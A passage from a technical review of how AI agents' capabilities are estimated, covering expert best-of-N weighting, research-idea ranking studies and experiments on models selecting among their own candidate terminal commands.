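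A table for converting bits into success rates could not fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine an easy task that takes few bits and a hard task that takes many. Someone then adds trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each extra step adds at least one bit but barely changes the chance of success. After enough of them, the easy task takes as many bits as the hard one, although the agent still solves it far more often. The table would then have to convert the same number of bits into two very different success rates. A different assumption about the expert's choices might reduce the problem, but the researchers doubt it would eliminate it.

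### What the right correction would be

Højmark and colleagues trace the error to a rule from statistics called importance sampling. To study a rare event, a researcher can deliberately make it more common, as long as they then give each occurrence less weight. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it tries an unusual approach, which it does in 1% of runs. If the researcher makes it try that approach in 50% of runs, successes become 50 times more frequent, and each one should count as 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 of a success. In general, the correct weight for an outcome x is

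w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its probability when the agent works alone and q(x) is its probability under the altered procedure.

Expert best-of-N also makes success more common, because the expert steers the agent. But it weights each step by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is not p/q. When nearly every action the model proposes at a step would make progress, the expert changes almost nothing, so the right weight for that step is close to 1. The formula's weight can't exceed 1/2. If the model makes progress in 95% of its samples at each of eight steps, and a single bad step ruins the run, the agent will succeed 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time, but the formula gives at most (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

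The weight can also be too high. A model might write one useful command 2% of the time and spread the other 98% over hundreds of useless ones, none of them above 1%. The useful command appears at least once among 16 samples with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28, and whenever it appears, it ranks first. The expert then chooses it, and the step counts as 1/2 instead of 0.02. If the evaluators also discard runs in which the command never appeared, those failures don't lower the estimate. The ten tasks in the test show only underestimates, but evaluators can't assume that the method will always underestimate.

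### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The software again samples several candidates at each step, but keeps duplicates. The expert counts how many would make progress, then chooses the best one for the agent to carry out. If 9 of 10 candidates would make progress at the first step, 5 of 10 at the second and all 10 at the third, the estimated success rate is roughly 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.45. (The researchers combined the fractions with a Bayesian calculation, which gives slightly different figures.)

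This removes the fixed penalty for easy steps. With ten candidates per step and three guided runs per task, the estimate for the doubling task was 0.984, close to the true 0.96. For the debugging task it was 0.298, against a measured 0.40. Across all ten tasks, the estimates were off by 0.20 on average, which is much better than expert best-of-N but slightly worse than milestones. The researchers counted failed runs as zero this time.

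Large errors remained. For the freon task, the new estimate was 0.239, although GPT-4o solved it 91% of the time. The method assumes that an agent will never solve the task once it takes a candidate the expert rejected. But agents often notice and correct their mistakes, and the better they are at this, the more the method will underestimate them. This may explain the low estimate for the freon task.

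The estimate can also be too high because the expert always continues with the best candidate, which may make later steps easier than they would have been after a merely acceptable one. For a task involving Fibonacci numbers, the estimate was 0.366 and the measured rate was 0.29.

### Guidance with exact weights

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow methods from other fields that estimate rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from physical simulation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often a model writes something harmful, such as a toxic story.

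The software writes many responses in parallel and gives each an equal weight. It periodically pauses to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and only one of them seems to be turning toxic. The software might continue 50 copies of that one, with a weight of 0.0002 each, and 50 responses drawn from the other 99, with a weight of 0.0198 each. If ten of the copies end up toxic and no other response does, the estimated probability of a toxic response is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002.

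Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average whatever signal the software uses to group the responses, though a poor signal makes it noisier. Expert best-of-N has no such guarantee, because its weights depend on the chosen candidate's rank, not on how likely the agent was to reach it.

An expert's judgement could in principle be used to choose among an agent's unfinished attempts. But copying an agent halfway through a task would also mean copying its files and the programs it is running, whereas the experiments by Liu and colleagues involved only text.

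### How much of the solution comes from the expert

When an expert chooses among the actions a model proposes, those choices contribute to the solution. Completing a task this way therefore doesn't show that the model could have done it alone, even though the model wrote every action.

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model proposes a useful action 10% of the time at each step, and the agent can't recover from a wrong step. Alone, the agent will succeed with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion attempts. If a perfect expert chooses among 16 candidates at each step, the chance that at least one of them is useful is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81, so the same model will complete all ten steps with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 13%. Several guided runs would probably produce a success, and a report that mentioned only this success would greatly overstate what the agent can do alone.

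At each step, an expert choosing among N candidates can make a useful action at most N times as likely, because the chance that at least one of N candidates is useful is never more than N times the chance that a single one is. With 16 candidates, the limit is a factor of 16, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits. (The method's formula can assign 8.1 bits to the last of 16 candidates because it assumes that experts seldom choose it.) Ten steps allow up to 40 bits, or a factor of about a trillion. In the example, the expert made a useful action about eight times as likely at each step, which is 3 bits per step and 30 bits in total.

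The expert usually adds less than the maximum. If 15 of 16 candidates are useful, choosing well hardly differs from choosing at random. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on generating images, makes a similar calculation for a person who repeatedly picks the best of four pictures. Each round adds at most 2 bits, and probably fewer, because someone who knew the person's taste could have predicted many of the choices.

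A selector can contribute without being better at the task than the agent. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent scored the possible actions at each turn, and the software let the player choose only among those with scores close to the best. Players with this help did about 30% better than people playing without it and over 2% better than the agent playing alone, even though people without help did much worse than the agent. The agent was built for this game and was not a language model, but the result is direct evidence that a person choosing from a machine's shortlist can improve on the machine's own ranking.

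Other kinds of help can contribute more than choosing among the model's actions, because they can introduce ideas the model never had. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated office work that required finding missing information by searching files or asking colleagues. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 when people gave it increasingly detailed hints about how to plan the work. Letting the agent learn from its own earlier attempts added only 0.04.

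*Instruction Agent* (2025) went further and gave an agent written step-by-step instructions based on recordings of people doing the tasks. The agent completed 60% of 20 computer tasks that leading agents had all failed. Because the instructions contained the whole plan, this shows that the agent could follow a solution, not that it could find one. An expert who may only choose among the model's candidates can't supply a missing action, so success under expert best-of-N is better evidence of the model's own ability than success with hints or instructions.

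How often an expert steps in is a poor measure of how much they contributed. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent crafting objects could call an expert after a set number of failures. For a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Raising it further made the success rate drop sharply, because the agent could get into situations it couldn't escape. For a wooden sword, a simpler task, success stayed at 100% with up to five failures allowed. A single expert choice can therefore decide a long task if it comes at the right moment, but it changes little at an easy step.

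### What a guided success is evidence for

A completed guided run shows that at every step, the 16 samples included an action good enough to continue. However, the model produced these actions in situations that the expert's earlier choices had created. An agent working alone might have broken its software at the second step and never reached the situation where it would propose a clever action at the ninth.

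When a guided run fails, the model may still be able to do the task. If the model writes the necessary action 5% of the time, a set of 16 samples will lack it 44% of the time, though an agent that can try repeatedly may well find it. The expert may also reject a good action because it looks odd.

The indexes are evidence of how well the model ranks actions by probability, if evaluators report them for each step. A list such as 1, 1, 9, 1, 12 shows that the model ranked well at three steps and badly at two, which readers can't tell from the single number calculated from it (about 0.000009). Evaluators can then check whether the useful actions at the two bad steps were simply longer than the others.

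How often the agent succeeds alone is a separate question, and the reliable way to answer it is to run the agent without the expert. When success is too rare for that, evaluators need a method with correct weights. Without one, they can report the success as guided and describe the expert's help.

A 2026 mathematics challenge showed how easily a model's own results can be confused with results that depend on human help. First Proof set ten research-level problems and barred human mathematical input. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that experts thought at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. For some problems, OpenAI had published the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Staff had also suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. OpenAI acknowledged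 that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. In Scientific American, the mathematician Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked of such submissions, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

The organisers ran every query themselves in the second round, according to Harvard FAS, so no company could choose among its model's attempts. Scientific American reports that the four AI systems together solved six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly. This counts a problem as solved if at least one system solved it, so each system's own score may be lower.

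Evaluators can also measure how much help an agent needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone. If its success rate is below a set target, a user becomes more involved, recording what they do, until the agent reaches the target. This gives the minimum involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. In expert best-of-N, the expert would first choose actions at only a few steps, then at more as needed. Comparing the success rates would show which of the expert's choices the agent needed.

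## Experts re-ranking a model's research ideas

Experts can choose among a model's complete research proposals as well as its single steps. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) generated thousands of ideas with a language model, then compared the model's top-ranked ideas with those a researcher picked from the same pool. The method is best-of-N with a very large N, except that the selector keeps several ideas per topic instead of one.

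### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factuality, coding and safety. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short seed ideas. Software compared their meanings and discarded any that closely resembled an earlier one, which left about 200 per topic, or 5%. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating more would have added little.

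The same model then ranked its own surviving ideas. To choose a ranking method, the researchers took 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, rewrote them as proposals, and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 61.1%. Models did poorly at predicting a paper's review score directly.

To turn comparisons into a ranking, the researchers used a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess. In each round, every proposal is paired with another that has a similar number of wins, and the winner gets a point. Five rounds with 200 proposals take 500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 19,900. When the researchers ranked the ICLR papers this way, the top ten had an average review score of 6.42 and the bottom ten 4.69.

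The tournament needs few comparisons but gives only a rough ranking. Only about 6 of 200 proposals can win all five rounds, so one wrong comparison can keep a very good idea out of the top group. If the best proposal won each comparison with probability 0.714, it would win all five only 19% of the time. An outstanding proposal should win more often, but the ranker may be less accurate on untested ideas than on ICLR papers.

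### The ranker's picks and the expert's picks

The study compared three sets of 49 ideas. Human researchers wrote the first set, the second contained the model's top-ranked ideas, and Si picked the third by hand from the model's pool. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin. Seventy-nine expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 on five measures. The p-values in the table compare each set of the model's ideas with the human ideas. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

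| Measure | Human ideas | Ranker's picks | Expert's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 (p < 0.01) | 5.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 (p = 0.04) | 5.46 (p < 0.01) |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 (p = 1.00) | 6.44 (p = 1.00) |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 (p = 0.67) | 5.55 (p = 0.29) |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 (p = 1.00) | 5.34 (p = 0.04) |

These tests treat every review as a separate data point. When the researchers used one average score per idea, both sets of the model's ideas still beat the human ideas on novelty, but only the expert's picks did so on excitement. The overall scores of the expert's picks were still higher than those of the human ideas, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

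The expert's picks scored higher than the ranker's on all five measures. None of the published tests compares these two sets directly, but their overlap allows a rough estimate. According to the paper's text, 17 of the expert's 49 picks were also the ranker's, although the table's counts by topic add up to 18. The shared ideas can't contribute to the difference, so all of it comes from the other 32. Based on the average scores per idea, these 32 must have scored about 0.75 points higher overall than the ones they replaced. This difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but it reflects one expert's taste.

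The ranker and the expert shared 17 picks across the seven topics, far more than chance would produce. Each chose between 4 and 11 ideas per topic from a pool of about 200, and two random selections of this size would have about two ideas in common across all the topics. They agreed more on some topics than on others, sharing 5 of 10 picks on multilingual prompting but only 2 of 11 on factuality.

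The expert chose better ideas than the ranker by the reviewers' standards. Nobody reviewed a random selection from the pool or all of the ideas in it, so we don't know whether the ranker chose better than chance or how much better the best ideas in the pool were. The fraction recovered therefore can't be calculated.

### How well anyone predicts the reviewers

Si and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the quarter of ideas with the highest review scores from the quarter with the lowest. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

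| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, predicting other reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring directly | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the AI Scientist, an automated research system | 43.3% |

The researchers concluded that models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably. However, the models' results are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the test used 60 ideas. If so, the best model, Claude, was only two ideas above chance, and human reviewers were less than two ideas ahead of it. This is too little data to show that people were better judges than Claude, but it suggests that neither people nor models judged the ideas well.

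Agreement among human reviewers of ICLR papers was 71.9% by the same measure. Those reviewers read finished papers with results, which gave them much more to agree on. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested those guesses. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the first study, within the topics they preferred. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. The finished projects received 181 reviews from 58 experts who did not know where the ideas came from.

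| Measure | Model's ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work began and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, but none of the final differences was significant when the analysis used one average score per idea.

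Part of the fall in scores may be regression to the mean. The model's ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00 before execution, while both full sets of the model's ideas averaged about 5.5. If some of that difference was luck, the scores would probably have dropped in any second review. But the final score of 4.13 is far below 5.5, so luck can't explain the whole fall.

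The reviews suggest why the first scores were too high. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". After execution, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and poorly chosen metrics. In six cases, the model had proposed a study with human evaluators, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead because of the human study's cost. In at least one of these cases, the human study was a major reason for reviewers' early excitement. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

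An idea's scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, and for the model's ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This undermines the use of expert judgement as the standard for the model's ranker. When an expert and the ranker pick different ideas, the expert may be wrong. The follow-up also treated all the model's ideas as one group, so we can't tell whether the expert's picks turned out better than the ranker's.

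### Predicting results instead of opinions

A better test is to ask which of two ideas will get better results, then check the answer against experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, described without their results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the better method 77% of the time.

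They then gave 45 of the pairs, all about language processing, to 25 researchers. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as their answer.

| Who predicted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Majority of five researchers | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |

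The experts as a group did no better than chance. The model's lead of seven pairs over them is suggestive, but 45 pairs are too few to measure it precisely. It led the best individuals by only two pairs, though Wen and colleagues picked those individuals by their results on the same pairs, which overstates their ability. Ideas that involved complicated mathematics but did not work often misled the experts but not the model.

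Wen and colleagues also tried the trained model on 33 pairs based on the ideas from the execution study. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair set a new idea against an existing baseline method, so the test did not measure whether the model could rank the new ideas against each other.

Wen and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 every pair of ideas twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Without special training, the model was right on about 51% of pairs, which they describe as no better than random guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), who used the same rule in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, point out that random guessing scores about 25% under it. Guessing once per pair and keeping the same choice in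 both orders would still score 50%, so the right baseline depends on how often the model changed its answer. If it did so on 30% of pairs, for instance, it was right on 73% of the rest. The untrained model may therefore have been better at comparing ideas than its score suggests.

Mule and colleagues found that a small, 8-billion-parameter model trained on past results picked the better idea in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. But the test ideas came from the same period as the training ideas and often from the same leaderboards. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%.

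### What current models can predict

The best models now agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other, whereas a 2024 study found that models agreed with them less. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, and it matched the experts' level of agreement on every measure except soundness.

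*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found mixed results with older models. In it, 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons of AI-generated ideas. Fourteen models matched the experts' votes on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time, with ties counting as half. They did worst on feasibility, where only three models exceeded 60%.

The models agreed least with experts on feasibility and soundness, which matter a lot to whether an idea will work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in the ideas models generate. In blind review, AI proposals scored 20 points below actual 2026 papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation, so a judge impressed by good writing could easily overrate them. Even a model that agreed perfectly with experts would repeat their mistakes, including those the execution study exposed.

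Models have also become better at predicting results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to machine-learning programs, then ran each change once. Five models predicted the new scores without special training. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the 269 changes analyzed. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

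If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, a model's top-ranked idea gives on average √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. This fraction recovered is √0.49 = 0.70 for Opus 5.5 and 0.36 for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models. These figures may be too high for ordinary research, because in half of the cases Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would lower the score. A real shortlist contains only ideas that someone hopes will help, and these are probably harder to tell apart. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

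Even the best model made large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to a program that identifies dog breeds, expecting it to lower the program's score. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose substantially.

These results cover small experiments with clear measures of success, and broader predictions are harder. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), leading models correctly predicted whether particular scientific advances would happen 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been correct 57% of the time.

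Researchers can run the experiments instead of relying on predictions. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically implements and tests a model's ideas. When they used the results as rewards for training the model, its ideas improved on average, but the best ones did not, because the model converged on simple ideas.

Running every idea often takes too much compute, so research agents have to choose which ones to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent chooses. At each step, the open model Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 candidate programs, then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament to pick one to run. The agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each. On each task, a score of 0 is the worst result of any agent, and 1 is the best published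 result.

| How the agent chose | Average score | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.684 | 0 |
| Model's own judgement | 0.711 | 0.36 |
| Model's judgement after small pilot experiments | 0.729 | 0.60 |
| Oracle that knows each candidate's test score | 0.759 | 1 |

Self-ranking therefore recovered about a third of the possible gain without running any of the rejected candidates. The oracle picks the program with the best immediate score, which may not be the best one to build on, so it is not a strict upper limit. Pilot experiments raised the fraction to 0.60, but the time they took slowed the agent's early progress.

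## Asking a model to judge its own candidate actions

Foster and colleagues could compare self-ranking with an oracle that had access to each candidate program's test score. An agent's next command has no such score, so Kang and colleagues kept the generator fixed, changed only the selector, and counted how many tasks the agent completed with each one.

### Listwise, pointwise and pairwise judging

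A model can judge eight candidate actions in three formats.

In listwise judging, the selector reads all eight candidates at once and names the best in one call. In Kang and colleagues' version, the software shuffles the candidates and labels each with a letter. The model has to weigh eight commands, some of them very long, in a single reply that contains only a reason of at most 30 words and the letter of its choice.

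In pointwise judging, the selector scores each candidate without seeing the others, and the software picks the one with the highest score. This takes eight calls, which can run at the same time. The prompt asks the model to predict what the command will do, then score it from 0 to 10. It also limits some scores. For example, an action that only prepares for later work should normally get at most 5, and declaring the task finished without evidence at most 2.

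Separate scores are useful only if a 6 means the same for every kind of action. Coarse scales also produce ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model scored a correct and an incorrect attempt at a database task from 1 to 5 and gave both the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by asking a specially trained model for several yes-or-no verdicts on each action and averaging them.

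In pairwise judging, the selector compares two candidates at a time. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls. For each pair, the model writes a short comparison, scores both actions from 1 to 10 and names a winner or a tie. In the web application example, the action that repaired the test settings beat the one with the wrong option 9 to 3 and the unconnected configuration file 9 to 2.

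The software combines these results into a win rate that gives clear victories more weight. If a comparison ends with scores s_A and s_B, its weight is

w = max(|s_A − s_B| / 9, 0.1),

and a candidate's final score is the total weight of its wins (ties count half) divided by the total weight of all its comparisons. A candidate that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 gets 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.11) ≈ 0.86.

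Kang and colleagues saved a few calls by using a tournament designed by Kwok and colleagues. The software arranges the eight candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, which takes eight calls. It then compares the four candidates with the best results with every candidate they have not yet met. This skips only the pairs of lower-ranked candidates that were not neighbours.

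| Format | Candidates per call | Calls for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 8 | 1 |
| Pointwise | 1 | 8 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 2 | 28 |
| Pairwise, tournament | 2 | 22 to 25 |

An attempt at a task takes about 20 steps, so the tournament needs roughly 450 to 500 judging calls per attempt, compared with 20 for listwise judging.

### The same generator with different selectors

The generator in the main experiment was TMAX-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. The tasks came from TerminalBench-Lite, which contains command-line problems in areas such as software engineering, data processing and security. The agent attempted each of 98 tasks three times, for 294 attempts. With selection, it generated eight candidate actions at every step.

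The strongest selector was GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model. The last column of the table shows how much of its gain each of the other selectors achieved:

share = (pass@1 with the selector − 50.00) / (68.03 − 50.00).

| Selector | Successful attempts | Pass@1 | Share of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one action per step) | 147 | 50.00% | 0% |
| First candidate in a valid format | 146 | 49.66% | −2% |
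| TMAX-9B, listwise | 150 | 51.02% | 6% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 154 | 52.38% | 13% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 161 | 54.76% | 26% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, pairwise | 168 | 57.14% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 200 | 68.03% | 100% |

The candidates evidently included much better actions than the ones TMAX-9B usually picked. Running the first valid candidate of eight brought no improvement, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from choosing better actions, not just from discarding malformed commands.

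These shares differ from the "fraction recovered" defined earlier because they use GPT-5.6 Sol in place of a perfect judge. A perfect judge would probably have done better, which would make every share smaller.

Extra candidates also helped more with a better selector. Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight raised pass@1 from 64.63% to 68.03% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the selector, but only from 54.42% to 54.76% with TMAX-9B judging candidates in pairs.

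With 98 tasks, the smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from pairwise self-ranking runs from −0.68 to +10.20 points. That is −4% to 57% of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, even if Sol's gain is treated as exact. The trained selector's interval, +1.36 to +12.93 points, excludes zero. Kang and colleagues give no interval for listwise self-ranking, but it had only three more successful attempts than no selection.

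### Is it the comparison or the extra writing?

Pairwise judging also produces far more text than the other formats. TMAX-9B wrote about 126,000 tokens of judgements per attempt in the pairwise format, compared with 7,000 in the pointwise and 600 in the listwise. The pairwise advantage might therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from comparing two actions at a time.

To test this, Kang and colleagues had the model answer each comparison with a single token, A or B, then averaged the probabilities of these two tokens over each candidate's comparisons. This method combines stated judgement with probability ranking. It uses the probability of a verdict on the action rather than the probability of the action's text, so long commands aren't penalized for their length.

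With TMAX-9B, the one-token version raised pass@1 to 56.12%, slightly above the 54.76% with written reasoning. This suggests that the comparisons themselves helped. But the one-token version did worse than written reasoning when the agent generated only four candidates per step (52.72% against 54.42%), and also with the 4-billion-parameter (38.10% against 41.50%) and 27-billion-parameter (71.77% against 73.13%) versions of the model. Written reasoning may help some models, but all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

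Spending more computation on judging did not reliably improve results. When the trained selector answered each comparison five times instead of once, pass@1 fell from 57.14% to 53.40%. More detailed scoring criteria raised pass@1 for untrained pairwise judging only from 54.76% to 55.10%, while more than doubling the output. Letting the untrained selector reason at length before answering did raise pass@1, but required nearly five times as much output.

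The wording of the prompt probably matters too. In the task with the contradictory example, the selector was following its prompt when it chose the rewrite over an investigation, since the prompt instructed it to prefer actions that move the task towards completion over ones that only produce more observations. Some of the selector's mistakes may therefore come from its instructions, and a different prompt could change the results for any of the formats.

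### Learning from a stronger model's comparisons

To train the selector, Kang and colleagues collected 732 attempts by TMAX-9B at 244 difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of candidate actions from these attempts, producing about 117,000 judgements. Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of TMAX-9B to reproduce the stronger model's reasoning, scores and preferences, a technique called distillation. The original TMAX-9B still generated the agent's actions.

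Strictly speaking, the trained selector no longer ranks its own actions, because its weights differ from the generator's and it has learned from another model. Its 40% share shows that a model of this size can learn to judge better than the generator does by default.

On 21 tasks not used for training, TMAX-9B agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 59.0% of pairs before training and 74.6% afterwards. Agreement on the best candidate rose from 38.5% to 57.8%. The trained selector agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol more often in the first four turns of an attempt (68.1%) than in turns 17 to 32 (54.1%), when there was more history to consider.

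Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the remaining disagreements. When it judged that the evidence clearly supported GPT-5.6 Sol's preference, it counted the case as a clear failure by the smaller selector and assigned it a cause.

| Cause of the clear failure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what a command does or whether it can run | 1,926 | 1,220 | −37% |
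| All other causes | 1,402 | 590 | −58% |
| Total | 3,328 | 1,810 | −46% |

Misjudging an action's effects or feasibility caused 67.4% of the clear failures after training, up from 58% before. The other causes included ignoring visible evidence, repeating earlier work and accepting an unfinished task as finished. Training reduced these failures more, perhaps because a selector can often spot them without predicting what a command will do.

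In one case, the agent was searching for a six-character password whose last two characters were lowercase letters. One candidate's C code generated these letters by adding a number to "a". The trained selector judged this code defective on the grounds that the number should come first, although order doesn't affect a sum. It ranked the other candidate higher, 4 to 3. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the candidate with the valid code higher, 5 to 2.

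These counts depend on the judgement of two models from the same company. Nobody ran the rejected commands, so some of the choices counted as failures may have been good.

### Other model sizes and tasks

Kang and colleagues repeated the pairwise experiment with the smaller and larger versions of TMAX. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the change, in percentage points.

| Generator | No selection | Self-ranking | Trained selector |
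|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | 38.78% | 41.50% (−3.06 to +8.84) | 43.88% (−0.68 to +10.88) |
| TMAX-9B | 50.00% | 54.76% (−0.68 to +10.20) | 57.14% (+1.36 to +12.93) |
| TMAX-27B | 71.09% | 73.13% (−3.74 to +7.48) | 76.19% (+0.34 to +9.86) |

GPT-5.6 Sol did not select actions for the 4B and 27B models, so there is no way to calculate what share of its gain they recovered.

None of the three self-ranking results is convincing alone, but the researchers also tested seven other combinations of model, software and benchmark. Across all ten, self-ranking raised pass@1 nine times, by up to 5.6 points, and left it unchanged once. If self-ranking had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 512 chance that all nine changes would be increases. The ten results are not fully independent, because several share a model or a set of tasks, but together they are good evidence that pairwise self-ranking helps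 a little.

The largest model in these tests was Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. Choosing among its own actions raised its pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, from 50.94% to 56.18%. Selection therefore still helps larger models, at least up to this size.

Each model also chose the best of three finished attempts at a task. This raised TMAX-9B's success rate by 5.10 points and TMAX-27B's by 2.38, but lowered TMAX-4B's from 38.78% to 34.69%. The drop is only weak evidence that small models systematically prefer bad attempts. TMAX-4B solved 34 tasks this way, while picking at random would be expected to solve 38 and would do at least as badly as TMAX-4B about one time in ten. When TMAX-4B chose among attempts already improved by the trained selector, its choices raised the success rate from 43.88% to 46.94%.

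The two kinds of selection can also be combined. When TMAX-9B chose each action by pairwise comparison and then chose among three complete attempts per task, it solved 61.22% of the tasks without extra training.

### Stronger selectors for larger agents

Bhandari and colleagues tested larger generators on the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B generated the actions, and two stronger open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chose among them. The selectors used only the listwise format because pairwise judging was too expensive in small trials. The agent attempted every task four times in each setting.

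| Selector | Candidates per step | Pass@1, Qwen3.6-35B | Pass@1, K2-Horizon-375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 47.5% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 53.1% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 52.5% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 58.1% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 52.2% | 76.1% |

Every combination improved on the agent working alone. Two candidates gave about the same results as one, and going from four to eight helped only when Kimi K3 selected actions for Qwen3.6-35B.

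The agents' average number of turns also fell, from 65–70 without selection to about 41 with four candidates and 34–37 with eight. They still used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total, because the models generated several candidates and wrote a judgement at every turn.

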